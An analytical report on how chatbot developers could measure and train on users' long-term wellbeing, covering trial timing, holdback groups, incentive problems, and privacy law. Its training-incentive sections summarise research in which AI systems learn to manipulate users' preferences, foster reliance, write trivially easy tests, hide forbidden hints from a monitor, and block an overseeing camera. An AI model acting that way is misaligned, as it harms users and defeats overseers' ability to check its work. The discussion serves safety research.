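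Suppose a trial takes about 18 weeks: two weeks to recruit users, three months for the outcome window, and three weeks to chase late answers and analyse the data. The table shows two such trials. One starts on the day Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.7, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*. The other starts when OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5, according to Brave New Coin's *OpenAI ships GPT-5.5 as agentic AI race turns into a weekly sprint*.

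| 2026 | Trial of Claude Opus 4.7 | Trial of GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Launch, recruitment starts | 16 April | 23 April |
| Recruitment ends | 30 April | 7 May |
| Last three-month survey | 30 July | 7 August |
| Result | 20 August | 28 August |
| Changes before the result | Opus 4.8 (28 May), Fable 5 (9 June), Sonnet 5 (30 June), Opus 5 (24 July) | GPT-5.5 Instant update (28 May), GPT-5.6 Sol (9 July), GPT-5.6 Sol retuned (6 August) |
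| Next launch | Fable 5.1 (1 September) | GPT-6 Astra (3 September) |

At both companies, the result would have arrived less than two weeks before another major launch. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI released Astra to selected customers first. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the August retuning, which came four weeks after the model's launch and was meant to make its facts more reliable and its answers more focused. In the same announcement, OpenAI changed the default model for free users.

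Anthropic released a new Opus model every 57 days on average between February and September, based on the date endoflife.date lists for Opus 5.5. A developer could start a trial with each release and get a result about every eight weeks, but each result would describe a model launched 18 weeks earlier. Two or three trials would have to run at once, each with its own users.

Waiting for the result before a general release would solve this but delay the release by 18 weeks. A four-week outcome window would halve the delay but miss effects that take longer to appear. The time each round takes also limits how much selection can improve a model. With time to build new candidates between trials, a developer might complete two rounds a year. Even if every new candidate kept the previous winner's advantage, two gains of 0.029 SD would add up to only about 0.06 SD a year.

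Trials with longer windows may not finish before the model is withdrawn. OpenAI plans to remove GPT-5.6 Sol from ordinary chats on 23 December, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. That is about 24 weeks after its launch, and a trial with a six-month window would take 31 weeks.

### Holdback groups and treatments that keep changing

Developers can measure long-term effects without delaying a release by keeping a random set of users, called a holdback group, on the old version while everyone else moves to the new one. Sigerson and colleagues found at least seven online platforms that had run experiments on a single feature for three months or more. Pinterest, for example, tested notification badges for over a year. The badges at first raised the number of daily users by 7%, but the effect later fell to 2.5%, so a short test would have overstated the lasting benefit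 almost threefold.

With a chatbot, the version that everyone else uses rarely stays the same for long. Suppose the holdback group keeps version A for three months, while other users get B in the first month, C in the second and D in the third. The comparison then measures:

E[Y(B, C, D) − Y(A, A, A)]

This is a fair estimate of how three months of updates affected people. It can't show whether B helped and C undid the benefit. It also doesn't give the effect of using D for three months, which the developer needs to know before keeping D.

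Creating a new holdback group at each release would separate the updates:

| Group | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original holdback | A | A | A |
| Second holdback | B | B | B |
| Third holdback | B | C | C |
| Everyone else | B | C | D |

Comparing the top two rows gives the effect of using B instead of A for three months. The middle two give the effect of moving from B to C for the last two months, and the bottom two give the effect of one month of D. With 6,300 survey answers in each group, the design would need about 25,000 people.

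Sigerson and colleagues say companies usually reserve long holdbacks for their most important changes, because maintaining old versions is costly and denies some users a better product. The second problem may be worse for chatbots, because people kept on a visibly weaker model might switch to a competitor and would then be less likely to answer the survey. If the old model turns out to be unsafe, the developer has to end the experiment.

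Product changes can also disrupt an experiment. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, suspended access three days later and restored it on 1 July. Users assigned to it at launch would have lost access for nearly three weeks. On 9 and 10 July, Anthropic introduced optional break reminders and a new memory system. If both arms get such features, the comparison stays fair, but it now applies to the two models with those features.

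When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 in March, it automatically moved existing conversations to newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* says that users whose menu was set to "Latest" move to GPT-6, while older models remain selectable. A company running a randomised experiment would have to keep comparing users by the version they were originally assigned, because a comparison between people who had moved and people who had chosen an older model would not be randomised.

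### When a finding applies to the next model

The finding that version B beat version A is of little use once the company has replaced both, but a finding about a behaviour, such as agreeing less in personal disputes, is more likely to remain useful. The published trials already depend on their findings applying to later models, since Luettgau and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT in February 2026.

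The finding carries over to a new model only if the original trial isolated the behaviour and the new model shows it to a similar degree in similar conversations. The developer can check the second condition in days by testing the new model on a fixed set of conversations. Anthropic does something like this for sycophancy. It gives a new model the first part of real conversations in which older versions were sycophantic, then grades how it continues them. On relationship advice, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, and the rate also fell on other topics.

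People's reactions to the behaviour may still change. Ruth might find disagreement thoughtful from a model with a memory of her earlier conversations, but find the same words dismissive from a model without one.

Repeating the same one-trait comparison on successive models would test this. Three trials with 2,100 users per arm give about the same combined precision as one trial with 6,300 per arm, and they also provide a rough check on whether the effect varies between models. If the effect stays similar across three generations, the developer has reasonable grounds for applying it to a fourth before the next trial ends.

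### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they do

OpenAI comes closest to endorsing long-term outcomes. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company is improving how it measures usefulness over the long term, instead of relying on whether people liked an answer in the moment. OpenAI doesn't specify what it measures or whether the result affects training or releases. It also says it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. Returning is a delayed outcome, but a lonely person who depends on the chatbot would score well on it.

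*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), a joint project of OpenAI and MIT, tracked how about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode changed their use over three months. The 981-person trial was part of the same project.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that that study gave OpenAI's safety researchers the idea of suggesting breaks to people in very long sessions. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed, and the company set the idea aside for months. The results came out in March 2025, and OpenAI introduced break reminders that August. The doubts about size had some basis, since even a comparison of two equal arms of 490 people could reliably detect only differences above about 0.18 SD. But the evidence those colleagues wanted would have taken the company months to collect.

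Anthropic has mostly studied conversations. Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) reports that, to protect users' privacy, Anthropic's 2025 research on emotional support looked at groups of conversations from many users and did not follow individuals over time. Anthropic's $5 million grant programme funds independent tests of how AI affects wellbeing. Its criteria include realistic multi-turn conversations and graders checked against experts, but not later measurements of users' lives.

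According to The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows how users develop emotional dependency on Claude*, the company's researchers also found that a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes preferred replies that could weaken a user's autonomy, even when a better reply was available.

In April 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it can't tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would otherwise have asked. It said interviewing people after they received guidance was a promising way to learn about real-world outcomes. Interviews could suggest which behaviours to test, but measuring the effects of those behaviours would also require random assignment. None of these documents describes using wellbeing measured months later to train a model or choose which version to release.

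## Incentives created by rewarding outcomes months ahead

If a developer overcame the noise and trained a chatbot on wellbeing scores collected eight weeks after each conversation, most of the chatbot's replies could raise those scores only by changing something that lasts, such as a habit, a friendship or what a user expects from other people. The training is meant to produce such changes, but users may not want some of them.

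### Myopic and non-myopic training

Divide a user's history into T steps, each with one reply and a reward r. In non-myopic training, a reply earns credit for its own reward and for all later ones:

credit for reply t = r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)

Later rewards depend on the user's mood, habits, relationships and beliefs at the time, which reply t may have changed. Myopic training credits the reply only with r(t), so those later effects don't count. If the only reward is a survey score in week eight, non-myopic training credits reply 140 in Ruth's history with the whole score, while myopic training gives it no credit.

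Training is non-myopic if it credits a reply for what happens afterwards, however soon or late the reward arrives. An expert might grade reply 140 two months later after reading the conversation only through that reply, and training on that grade would be myopic. Asking Ruth the next day whether she phoned her sister would give a much faster reward, but training on her answer would be non-myopic because it would credit the reply for something she did later.

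A longer horizon can change which first reply is best. Suppose Ruth describes the quarrel with her sister, and rates her mood out of 10 after that conversation and after another one a month later:

| First reply | First rating | Ruth a month later | Second rating | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takes her side | 8 | Still quarrelling | 4 | 12 |
| Suggests phoning her sister | 5 | Reconciled | 9 | 14 |
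| Offers to be the one she talks to instead | 7 | Has given up on her sister and talks to the assistant every night | 9 | 16 |

Myopic training favours taking her side. Training on the total reward favours the phone call over taking her side, but it favours replacing her sister over both.

### The argument for concern

The argument has three premises:

1. A later wellbeing score depends on the user's habits, relationships and choices.
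2. Training that credits a reply for the score also credits it for changing those things.
3. Some changes that raise the score are ones the user would not endorse.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give an example that fits all three. Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging does. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling content, which would have horrified her at the start.

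Suppose a user complains about a stressful job and the chatbot encourages him to resign. If the reward depends on wellbeing in week eight, and people who resign feel relieved by then, training will make this encouragement more common, even if their savings run out in month six. A longer outcome window would catch the money problems, but it wouldn't settle whether he endorses the change, because a man who cared about his career before resigning may care more about his free time afterwards. The encouragement might also be good advice. The concern is strongest if the chatbot persuades him by leaving out the risks, because he could object to that even if he is glad he left.

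Relying on the assistant is different because it may not raise the score at all. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became less lonely, so a reward based on loneliness might well discourage reliance. Kirk and colleagues found that warm models made people keener on AI companionship without changing their emotional health, so a reward based on emotional health would, on average, neither encourage nor discourage reliance. A questionnaire can also miss reliance. Someone who can no longer write a difficult email alone may feel fine while she has the assistant, and she would still have it when she took the survey.

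### Looking ahead as part of caring

The obvious reply is that caring about a person's future requires looking ahead. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that people trust mentors and therapists for their willingness to say unwelcome things. Their example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. Telling her that the other person is probably busy may be reasonable each time, but over several weeks it can delay an honest look at the situation, and grading each reply separately would not penalise it. They want companies to offer at least one optional mode trained for long-term wellbeing.

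Kirk and colleagues note that companies usually collect preferences from single interactions, which is when relationship-seeking AI is most appealing. Rewarding later outcomes can remove some bad incentives of this kind. In a model of clickbait by Carroll and colleagues, misleading headlines raise engagement today but damage trust later. A system that optimises one step at a time always chooses them, while one that plans further ahead doesn't.

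A longer horizon can also create incentives to influence people, because it allows influence that takes many steps and gives it more time to increase reward. In another example from the same paper, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He dislikes the first one (−100 points), but it turns him into a believer who values each later one at +100, so influencing him becomes worthwhile once the horizon reaches three steps.

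Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a simplified case in which a person's preferences can change only once, and permanently. If the changed person's average reward would be higher than any achievable without the change, making the change is always optimal over a long enough horizon. This could apply to a chatbot trained on regular satisfaction surveys if lowering Ruth's ambitions satisfied her more than any practical help could.

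### Whose judgement counts

A developer could try to rule out unwanted influence by deciding which of a person's changing preferences the reward should reflect. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of doing this and find that each either rewards undesirable influence in some cases or is too cautious to be useful.

A week-eight survey most resembles "final reward", in which the person at the end evaluates everything that happened. It ignores what the person wanted at the start, so it allows a system to score well by changing the person. Using the initial preferences instead can lock people into them. A therapy chatbot trained on what a user endorsed on the first day might keep encouraging unhealthy ways of thinking that the user would otherwise have come to question. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) raises a similar problem for whole societies, where systems tied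 to people's past preferences become increasingly misaligned as conditions change.

The most cautious of the eight options allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that this rule would often result in doing nothing. They accept that AI will influence people and propose limits on how, including that people should still endorse what happened when they look back on it. Used alone, this test has the same weakness as final reward, because a successfully manipulated person may endorse the manipulation. They therefore combine it with other limits, including protection against manipulation. The proposal is a mathematical sketch, and a developer would still have to measure quantities such as the conflict between someone's short-term wants and long-term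 values.

Rewarding wellbeing outcomes partly means choosing which routes to a higher score should earn credit. Learning to stay calm in a quarrel seems legitimate for almost anyone. Expecting less of other people usually doesn't seem legitimate, although a therapist might encourage it in someone with impossible standards. Since the same route can be right for one user and wrong for another, users should probably have most of the say in which routes count. Anderson and colleagues suggest letting users choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge, a collaborator or a coach, and letting them overrule it when it disagrees. They concede that defaults and labels would still influence what people choose.

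A stricter rule would credit only changes that a user welcomed in advance and still endorses afterwards. This would exclude both of Alice's problems, being changed against her earlier wishes and being stuck with those wishes. It would also exclude some good surprises, such as Ruth realising that the quarrel was mostly her own fault.

### How selection can reveal a hidden incentive

Myopic training may not avoid these questions. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that it can fail to stay myopic. In the paper, an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance, and hidden if the learning algorithm would still not learn it. Changing the algorithm can reveal a hidden incentive even if the reward stays the same.

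Their simplest test is a game in which a learner plays against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds half a point to the current round's reward and subtracts a full point from the next. A myopic learner should therefore defect every time and average −0.5, although constant cooperation would average 0. Ordinary myopic learners almost always defected.

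The researchers then trained many myopic learners in parallel and periodically replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Cooperation often spread, especially with large populations and frequent replacement. No learner received credit for future rewards, but those that happened to cooperate had better scores at the time of replacement, partly because they benefited from their own earlier cooperation.

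In a simulated news service, the same kind of selection made recommendations more accurate and also changed readers' interests faster and further. Myopia can also fail for other reasons. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, still cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs when it was set to ignore the future.

Choosing between chatbot versions by their week-eight scores works in a similar way. Suppose the developer trained every version only on immediate ratings, and one happens to lower users' expectations of their friends. If that raises its survey score, the developer will tend to release it. The pressure is much weaker than in the experiments because the developer chooses rarely and from only a few versions, but it would build up if each winner became the starting point for the next candidates.

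As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues also tested repeatedly moving learners between copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its own earlier actions. This greatly reduced cooperation in the game but didn't work well in the news simulation. A chatbot developer could do the equivalent by switching each user to a different version every week. No version would then get credit for what it had done to a user over two months, but the developer would lose the long-term comparison the trial was meant to provide.

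### Leaving some routes out of the reward

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a more selective remedy. They call part of a situation delicate if it is easy to manipulate and its ideal state is hard to specify, as with a person's political beliefs. Their method rewards an action only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part.

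In their toy example, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short way, and the agent can push that person into a river. Ordinary training teaches the agent to push. The new method calculates rewards as if the person stayed on the path whatever the agent did, so pushing gains nothing and the agent goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way.

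Suppose a reply raises Ruth's expected score by five points, two because she makes up with her sister and three because she stops expecting anything from her. A path-specific reward that treated her expectations as delicate would give the reply only the first two points. A randomised experiment would measure the total of five, but the paper explains that experiments generally can't separate such routes when effects unfold over several steps. To isolate the two points, the developer would need a trustworthy simulation of Ruth's life or strong assumptions about it.

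The researchers had such a simulation for the news service. They scored each recommendation system as if its recommendations had not changed readers' interests, then used those scores to choose among the systems. This reduced the drift in readers' interests with little loss of accuracy. Some drift remained because simulated readers became more interested in whatever they saw, even when the recommendations were random. A chatbot could likewise make people dependent even without an incentive to do so.

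### Rewarding forecasts instead of results

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, take the foresight out of the training procedure and leave it to an overseer. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Each action earns:

reward = immediate reward + approval

Approval is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what happens. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer. Training no longer rewards it for setting up situations where later rewards are easy to get.

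The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings:

- A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests, which bad programs could pass. MONA got a lower score in training but wrote better programs, judged by separate tests.
- A language model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided on them. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality predicted the right answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary, and a monitor failed to notice. With MONA it didn't.
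- An agent in a grid world had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera and push in two.

Inaccurate forecasts were often good enough. But the hidden hints returned when the researchers based approval in the loan task on the later decisions of a fixed copy of the model.

A developer could ask counsellors to read a conversation and predict which reply will help the user over the next two months, then train the model on those forecasts and never on the user's later score. The model would be unlikely to learn to lower people's expectations unless the counsellors approved, but it also couldn't learn anything helpful that they failed to recognise. Replacing the counsellors with a predictor fitted to real week-eight scores would remove much of this protection, because the predictor would score highly whatever had raised wellbeing scores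 in the past. Showing counsellors the results of randomised trials seems a reasonable compromise, since they can reject a finding if they dislike how the benefit came about.

MONA doesn't prevent flattery, because a single agreeable reply can win approval immediately. Farquhar and colleagues mentioned another group's proposal to reduce flattery by showing raters a simulation of what happens after each reply, but warned that this makes approval depend on outcomes again. They also advised against using MONA to train the systems of the time, because it can reduce performance and the risks were still limited.

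Overseers are imperfect, and *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested replacing the perfect overseer with a trained model. In the original grid-world data, the agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases with ordinary training and never with MONA. With the best learned overseer, the agent also never blocked the camera, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with perfect approval. The agent may simply have needed more training, since these runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, against about a million in the original.

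### Whether noise limits the danger

If a signal is too noisy for a chatbot to learn how to help people, it should also be too noisy for the chatbot to learn how to manipulate them. Learning a behaviour that raises the score by 0.05 SD takes the same number of users whether the behaviour is good or bad. The news simulation gives some support for this, because selection caused extra changes in readers' interests only among systems with accuracy above 60%. With today's survey numbers, a chatbot trained directly on week-eight scores would probably learn very little about either helping or manipulating people.

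The protection is uneven, though, because large effects are much easier to learn. In the earlier example where unhappy users stopped answering, it would take about 1,600 people to detect the false gain of 0.14 SD, compared with 12,600 for a real benefit of 0.05 SD. Behaviours that affect everyone are also easier to learn. The effect of a reply style that makes all users slightly more content with less would be easier to detect than that of equally effective advice about family quarrels, which only some users need.

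The protection that noise gives against learning harmful behaviour also disappears as a developer gets better at using the data. More surveys, better baselines and early predictors of wellbeing make it easier to learn both helpful behaviour and any harmful behaviour that raises the score.

Noise makes harm harder to detect. If a chatbot raised WHO-5 scores while making users 0.05 SD lonelier, the developer would need thousands of people to answer a separate loneliness survey to detect the change reliably.

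## Consent, privacy and data protection

To connect a wellbeing score with a chatbot's replies, a developer has to know whose score it is and keep that link for the whole outcome window. The other data it has to keep depends on whether it will use the scores to choose between versions of the chatbot or to train the chatbot on individual replies.

To compare versions, the developer needs only four facts about Ruth: how to contact her, which version she got, and her scores at the start and in week eight. Nobody has to read anything she wrote. To train on her score, the developer also needs all 300 exchanges, the memories and hidden instructions behind each reply, and the model's probability of producing that reply. With the 3.8 million users estimated earlier for randomising each reply, the database would hold more than a billion exchanges, along with the users' answers about mood.

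Replacing names with codes protects privacy only a little. In *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026), Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that supposedly anonymous chats spanning several months can easily identify a person. The chats also describe people who never consented, such as Ruth's sister.

### European rules

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats health data more strictly than most other personal data. Its definition of health data, published on EUR-Lex, covers any information that reveals a person's past, current or future mental health. A PHQ-9 score clearly qualifies, and a WHO-5 score almost certainly does too, because a low score is a suggested sign of poor wellbeing. A life satisfaction score is more debatable, but a developer who stores it next to conversations about depression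 shouldn't assume that the stricter rules don't apply.

*Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data* prohibits the use of health data unless an exception applies. For a chatbot company, the obvious exception is the person's explicit consent. Under the regulation, consent is presumed not to be freely given if it bundles uses that people could reasonably accept or refuse separately. Ruth should therefore be able to let her answers be used to compare versions but not to train a model.

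The GDPR's purpose limitation principle restricts what a company can do with data it already has. A new use must be compatible with the original purpose, and the GDPR treats research and statistics as compatible if there are suitable safeguards. Statistics means aggregate results that are not used to support decisions about any particular person. A comparison between two arms fits that definition well, but training fits it poorly because the resulting model will go on to treat people differently. A developer could call training research, since the GDPR counts privately funded technological development as research, but that would be hard to justify for routine product work.

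The company must also keep the data no longer than necessary and tell people how long that will be. Because it would be using health data on a large scale, it must first write an impact assessment explaining why the project needs the data, what could go wrong for the people involved and how the company will reduce those risks. If the remaining risk is high, the company has to consult the regulator.

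Companies often prefer to rely on "legitimate interest", which doesn't require consent. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, sets out a three-step test in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The company must have a lawful and clearly stated interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and people's own interests must not outweigh it. Developing a chatbot to assist users can pass the first step. Necessity is harder to show, because the regulator will ask whether a less intrusive method would work. A developer that could answer its question with four facts about each person would struggle to justify keeping the transcripts. A company that passes all three steps still needs an Article 9 exception for answers about health.

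These rules may change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed a negotiating position on amendments. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a new article would expressly allow companies to develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interest, but nothing is law yet, and Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, adds that the Council's text would let companies use sensitive data to train AI models, subject to safeguards. The European Commission's original proposal dealt with sensitive data that end up in a training set despite efforts to exclude them. A rule like that wouldn't obviously cover a survey designed to collect such data.

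### American rules

The main US health-privacy law, HIPAA, covers most healthcare providers, health insurers and the contractors that handle data for them. It would probably protect Ruth's answers if her clinic gave her the chatbot, but probably not if she downloaded the same chatbot herself.

Washington State's My Health My Data Act, in force since 2024, fills part of this gap for people in that state. A company needs consent to collect or use health data for anything beyond the service a person asked for. The law also covers health information that an algorithm infers from other data, so it would apply to a depression score predicted from conversations. People can require a company to delete their data, with fewer exceptions than under the GDPR, and can sue over violations. Research in the public interest is exempt if an independent ethics board approves and oversees it.

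Where HIPAA doesn't apply, much depends on what the company promised, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can still act against deceptive or unfair business practices. In 2023 it took action against BetterHelp, an online therapy company whose sign-up questionnaire asked about topics such as depression and earlier therapy. The FTC alleged that BetterHelp had promised to keep this information private and then shared it with Facebook, Snapchat and others for advertising. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million and to stop sharing health data for advertising, without admitting wrongdoing. A developer who told Ruth that her answers were "for research only" and then trained a commercial model on them would be taking a similar risk.

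| | Collecting scores | Comparing versions | Training on scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR | Explicit consent, a storage limit and an impact assessment | Probably a compatible statistical use | Separate explicit consent is safest |
| HIPAA | Applies only to chatbots run by or for healthcare organisations and insurers | Often allowed as quality improvement | Usually needs patients' authorisation or data without identifiers |
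| My Health My Data Act | Consent, unless the requested service needs the scores | Consent for this purpose, or ethics-approved research | Consent for this purpose |
| FTC | The company must describe the survey truthfully | Must match what the company told users | Must match what the company told users |

### Agreeing to be randomised

People who consent to a survey have not necessarily consented to an experiment. For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed the news feeds of 689,003 people without telling them, hiding some of their friends' positive posts from one group and some of the negative posts from another. People who saw fewer positive posts then used slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones. The largest effect was about 0.02 SD, less than half the difference a chatbot developer might expect between two versions.

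When Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics published the results of Facebook's emotional contagion experiment in 2014, they wrote that users had given informed consent by accepting the company's data policy. Journalists found that the policy hadn't mentioned research until four months after the experiment. Cornell University's ethics board had decided it didn't need to review the study, because Facebook had run the experiment itself. The journal published an expression of concern about consent and the lack of an opt-out, but noted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the federal rules for research on people. Facebook later set up an internal review process for sensitive studies.

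Defenders of such experiments point out that companies change their products all the time without asking anyone. If a developer would happily release either version A or version B to all users, giving each version to half of them exposes nobody to a new risk and teaches the company something. Michelle Meyer and colleagues found in 2019 that people often object to an experiment comparing two policies even when they would accept either one for everybody. That reaction is hard to defend, but the argument for experimenting without consent covers only versions the developer honestly considers acceptable. It wouldn't cover a deliberately sycophantic version like the one Ibrahim and colleagues tested on volunteers.

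For wellbeing trials, the dispute may not matter much in practice. The developer usually has to ask permission to collect health answers anyway, and can explain the randomisation on the same page. It can tell Ruth that she will get one of two versions with different conversational styles and that nobody knows which is better. Telling her which version is meant to be warmer could influence her answers, so the developer can withhold that detail until the trial ends.

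### Consent from someone in distress

Under the GDPR, consent isn't freely given if a person can't refuse without being worse off. Someone who opens a chatbot at two in the morning after a breakup may agree to anything to get a reply. The developer should ask at a calmer moment and make clear that the chatbot will work the same way whatever the answer. The developer could also ask again later, for example in week eight, before linking the final wellbeing score to any conversations.

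Excluding everyone in distress would be worse, because a bad version of the model is most likely to hurt them. Distress doesn't usually stop someone from understanding a simple choice, and the trial in Mexico recruited nearly 2,000 distressed women. But the last PHQ-9 question is about thoughts of death or self-harm, so a developer that includes it needs someone who can respond quickly to the answers. The PHQ-8 omits that question, so some researchers use it in surveys that nobody monitors.

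The chatbot should use a fixed consent text rather than improvise one. In *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, Jones (2026) reports that a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist told consumer groups testing it that anything they shared would stay "just between you and me". Smalley reports that another chatbot gave similar assurances while the company's privacy policy allowed the company to transfer personal data if the business was sold.

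Even a calm and careful user can consent more meaningfully to a comparison than to training. Ruth can understand that her score will help a developer choose between two versions. If the developer instead uses her score in training, to make some replies more common for millions of people, neither of them can foresee which behaviours it will reinforce.

### Withdrawing after the data have been used

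If Ruth withdraws her consent before the analysis, the developer can delete her scores and leave her out of it. After a comparison, deleting her score would change the average of a 20,000-person arm by at most 0.005 points, though many withdrawals could bias the result, much as missing answers do. The survey only affected which version the company released, so the released model does not contain her answers.

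Once a model has trained on Ruth's score, deleting her row from the database doesn't undo the training. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, and withdrawal doesn't make earlier use of the data unlawful. Ruth can also demand that the company erase her data if it has no other legal ground for keeping them, unless they are used for research that erasure would seriously impair. Whether this right extends to the model depends on whether the model still contains personal data. The EDPB regards a model as anonymous only if the chance of extracting training data about individuals, through attacks or ordinary questions, is insignificant. It doesn't assume that a model trained on personal data meets this standard.

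Retraining the model from scratch without Ruth's data would remove her influence completely, but doing so for every withdrawal would be far too expensive. Developers can reduce the cost by training separate parts of a system on data from separate groups of users, so that only one part needs retraining. Faster methods try to remove one person's influence from a finished model, but it is hard to verify that they have worked. A more realistic promise would let Ruth withdraw completely until training begins. If she withdrew later, the company would delete her records and exclude them from future training.

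If a faulty consent process makes data processing unlawful, European regulators can impose fines, temporarily limit the processing or order the erasure of the data, as A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* notes. In the US, the FTC required the photo app Everalbum in 2021 to delete both photos and the facial-recognition models it had built with them. But the EDPB says that if a company makes a model truly anonymous, unlawful training shouldn't affect the lawfulness of using it later.

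### What happened to Character.AI's chats

A promise about data is useful only while someone is obliged to keep it. Character.AI's parent company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and sought to sell its assets "free and clear" of other parties' claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Those assets included chats from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors.

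A coalition of 42 attorneys general objected to a plan to auction Character.AI users' private chats, pointing to the company's statement that it did not sell personal information for money (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats*, 2026). Under the proposed terms, the buyer wouldn't have had to follow the old privacy policy or honour deletion requests, and could have passed the data on. The chats were linked to users' profiles and IP addresses, and to risk scores that Character.AI had given users it flagged. A long trial would store wellbeing scores in the same kind of record.

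Saubestre told Smalley in October that the existing policy would bind a buyer unless users agreed to a change. That protection is weak, because under the contract signed in November the company's privacy promises would end when the sale closed, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. The US Justice Department's bankruptcy office had asked for an independent privacy ombudsman, noting that the company had changed its policy in July while looking for a buyer. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026) reports that the court appointed a monitor to review the sale.

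The company replied after the auction with *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), which says the winning bidder, Smirks and Pangs, will keep running the platform, so user data must move with it for people to keep their chats. The deal excludes the accounts and data of under-18s, and the bidder says it is committed to high privacy standards. The court still has to approve the sale, and hearings are due on 7 and 8 December.

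The company's argument is reasonable for chats, because a user who wants her chats back needs someone to keep them, but it wouldn't apply to survey scores, which the service doesn't need. A developer could have an independent research organisation hold the scores and the key that links them to accounts, under a contract that requires deletion on a fixed date and forbids any transfer. The contract is useful because the law may allow a sale. Washington's law, for example, normally requires a signed authorisation for selling health data but makes an exception for bankruptcies if the buyer complies with the law.

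### Adding noise to protect individuals

Differential privacy limits how much a result can reveal about any one person. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in Ruth's answer. A procedure M is differentially private if, for every set of possible results S:

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 1, Ruth's answer can't make any result more than e, or about 2.7, times as likely. The standard method adds random noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. The noise has an SD of:

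√2 × (the most one person can change the result) / ε

On a 0–100 scale, one person can change the average of 20,000 users by at most 100/20,000, or 0.005 points. Protecting the average therefore takes noise with an SD of √2 × 0.005, or about 0.007 points. If a user's phone adds the noise before sending the score, that person can change the score by the full 100 points, so the noise needs an SD of √2 × 100, or about 141 points. The outcome itself has an SD of 20, so the protected score is almost entirely noise.

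| | Noise added to the average | Noise added to each score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SD of the noise | 0.007 points | 141 points |
| Standard error of a 20,000-user average | 0.14 points | 1.01 points |
| Users per arm to detect 0.05 SD, no baseline survey | 6,300 | 320,000 |

Averaging cancels much of the noise in individual scores, but not enough. Even a more efficient scheme, in which each phone sends one of two possible values, needs nearly 30 times as many users as the unprotected scores would.

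Adding noise only to the average protects Ruth from anyone who reads the published result, but somebody still has to hold the true scores, and a hacker or a buyer could get that database. Secure aggregation can reduce this risk. The phones jointly add a small amount of noise and encrypt the scores so that the company can recover only the noisy total.

Each extra published result also weakens the privacy protection. To cover 100 published averages with the simple guarantee of ε = 1, a developer would need to add noise of about 0.7 points to each, close to the one-point effect it hopes to detect. The noise stays very small for a few planned comparisons but grows large in an open-ended search through subgroups.

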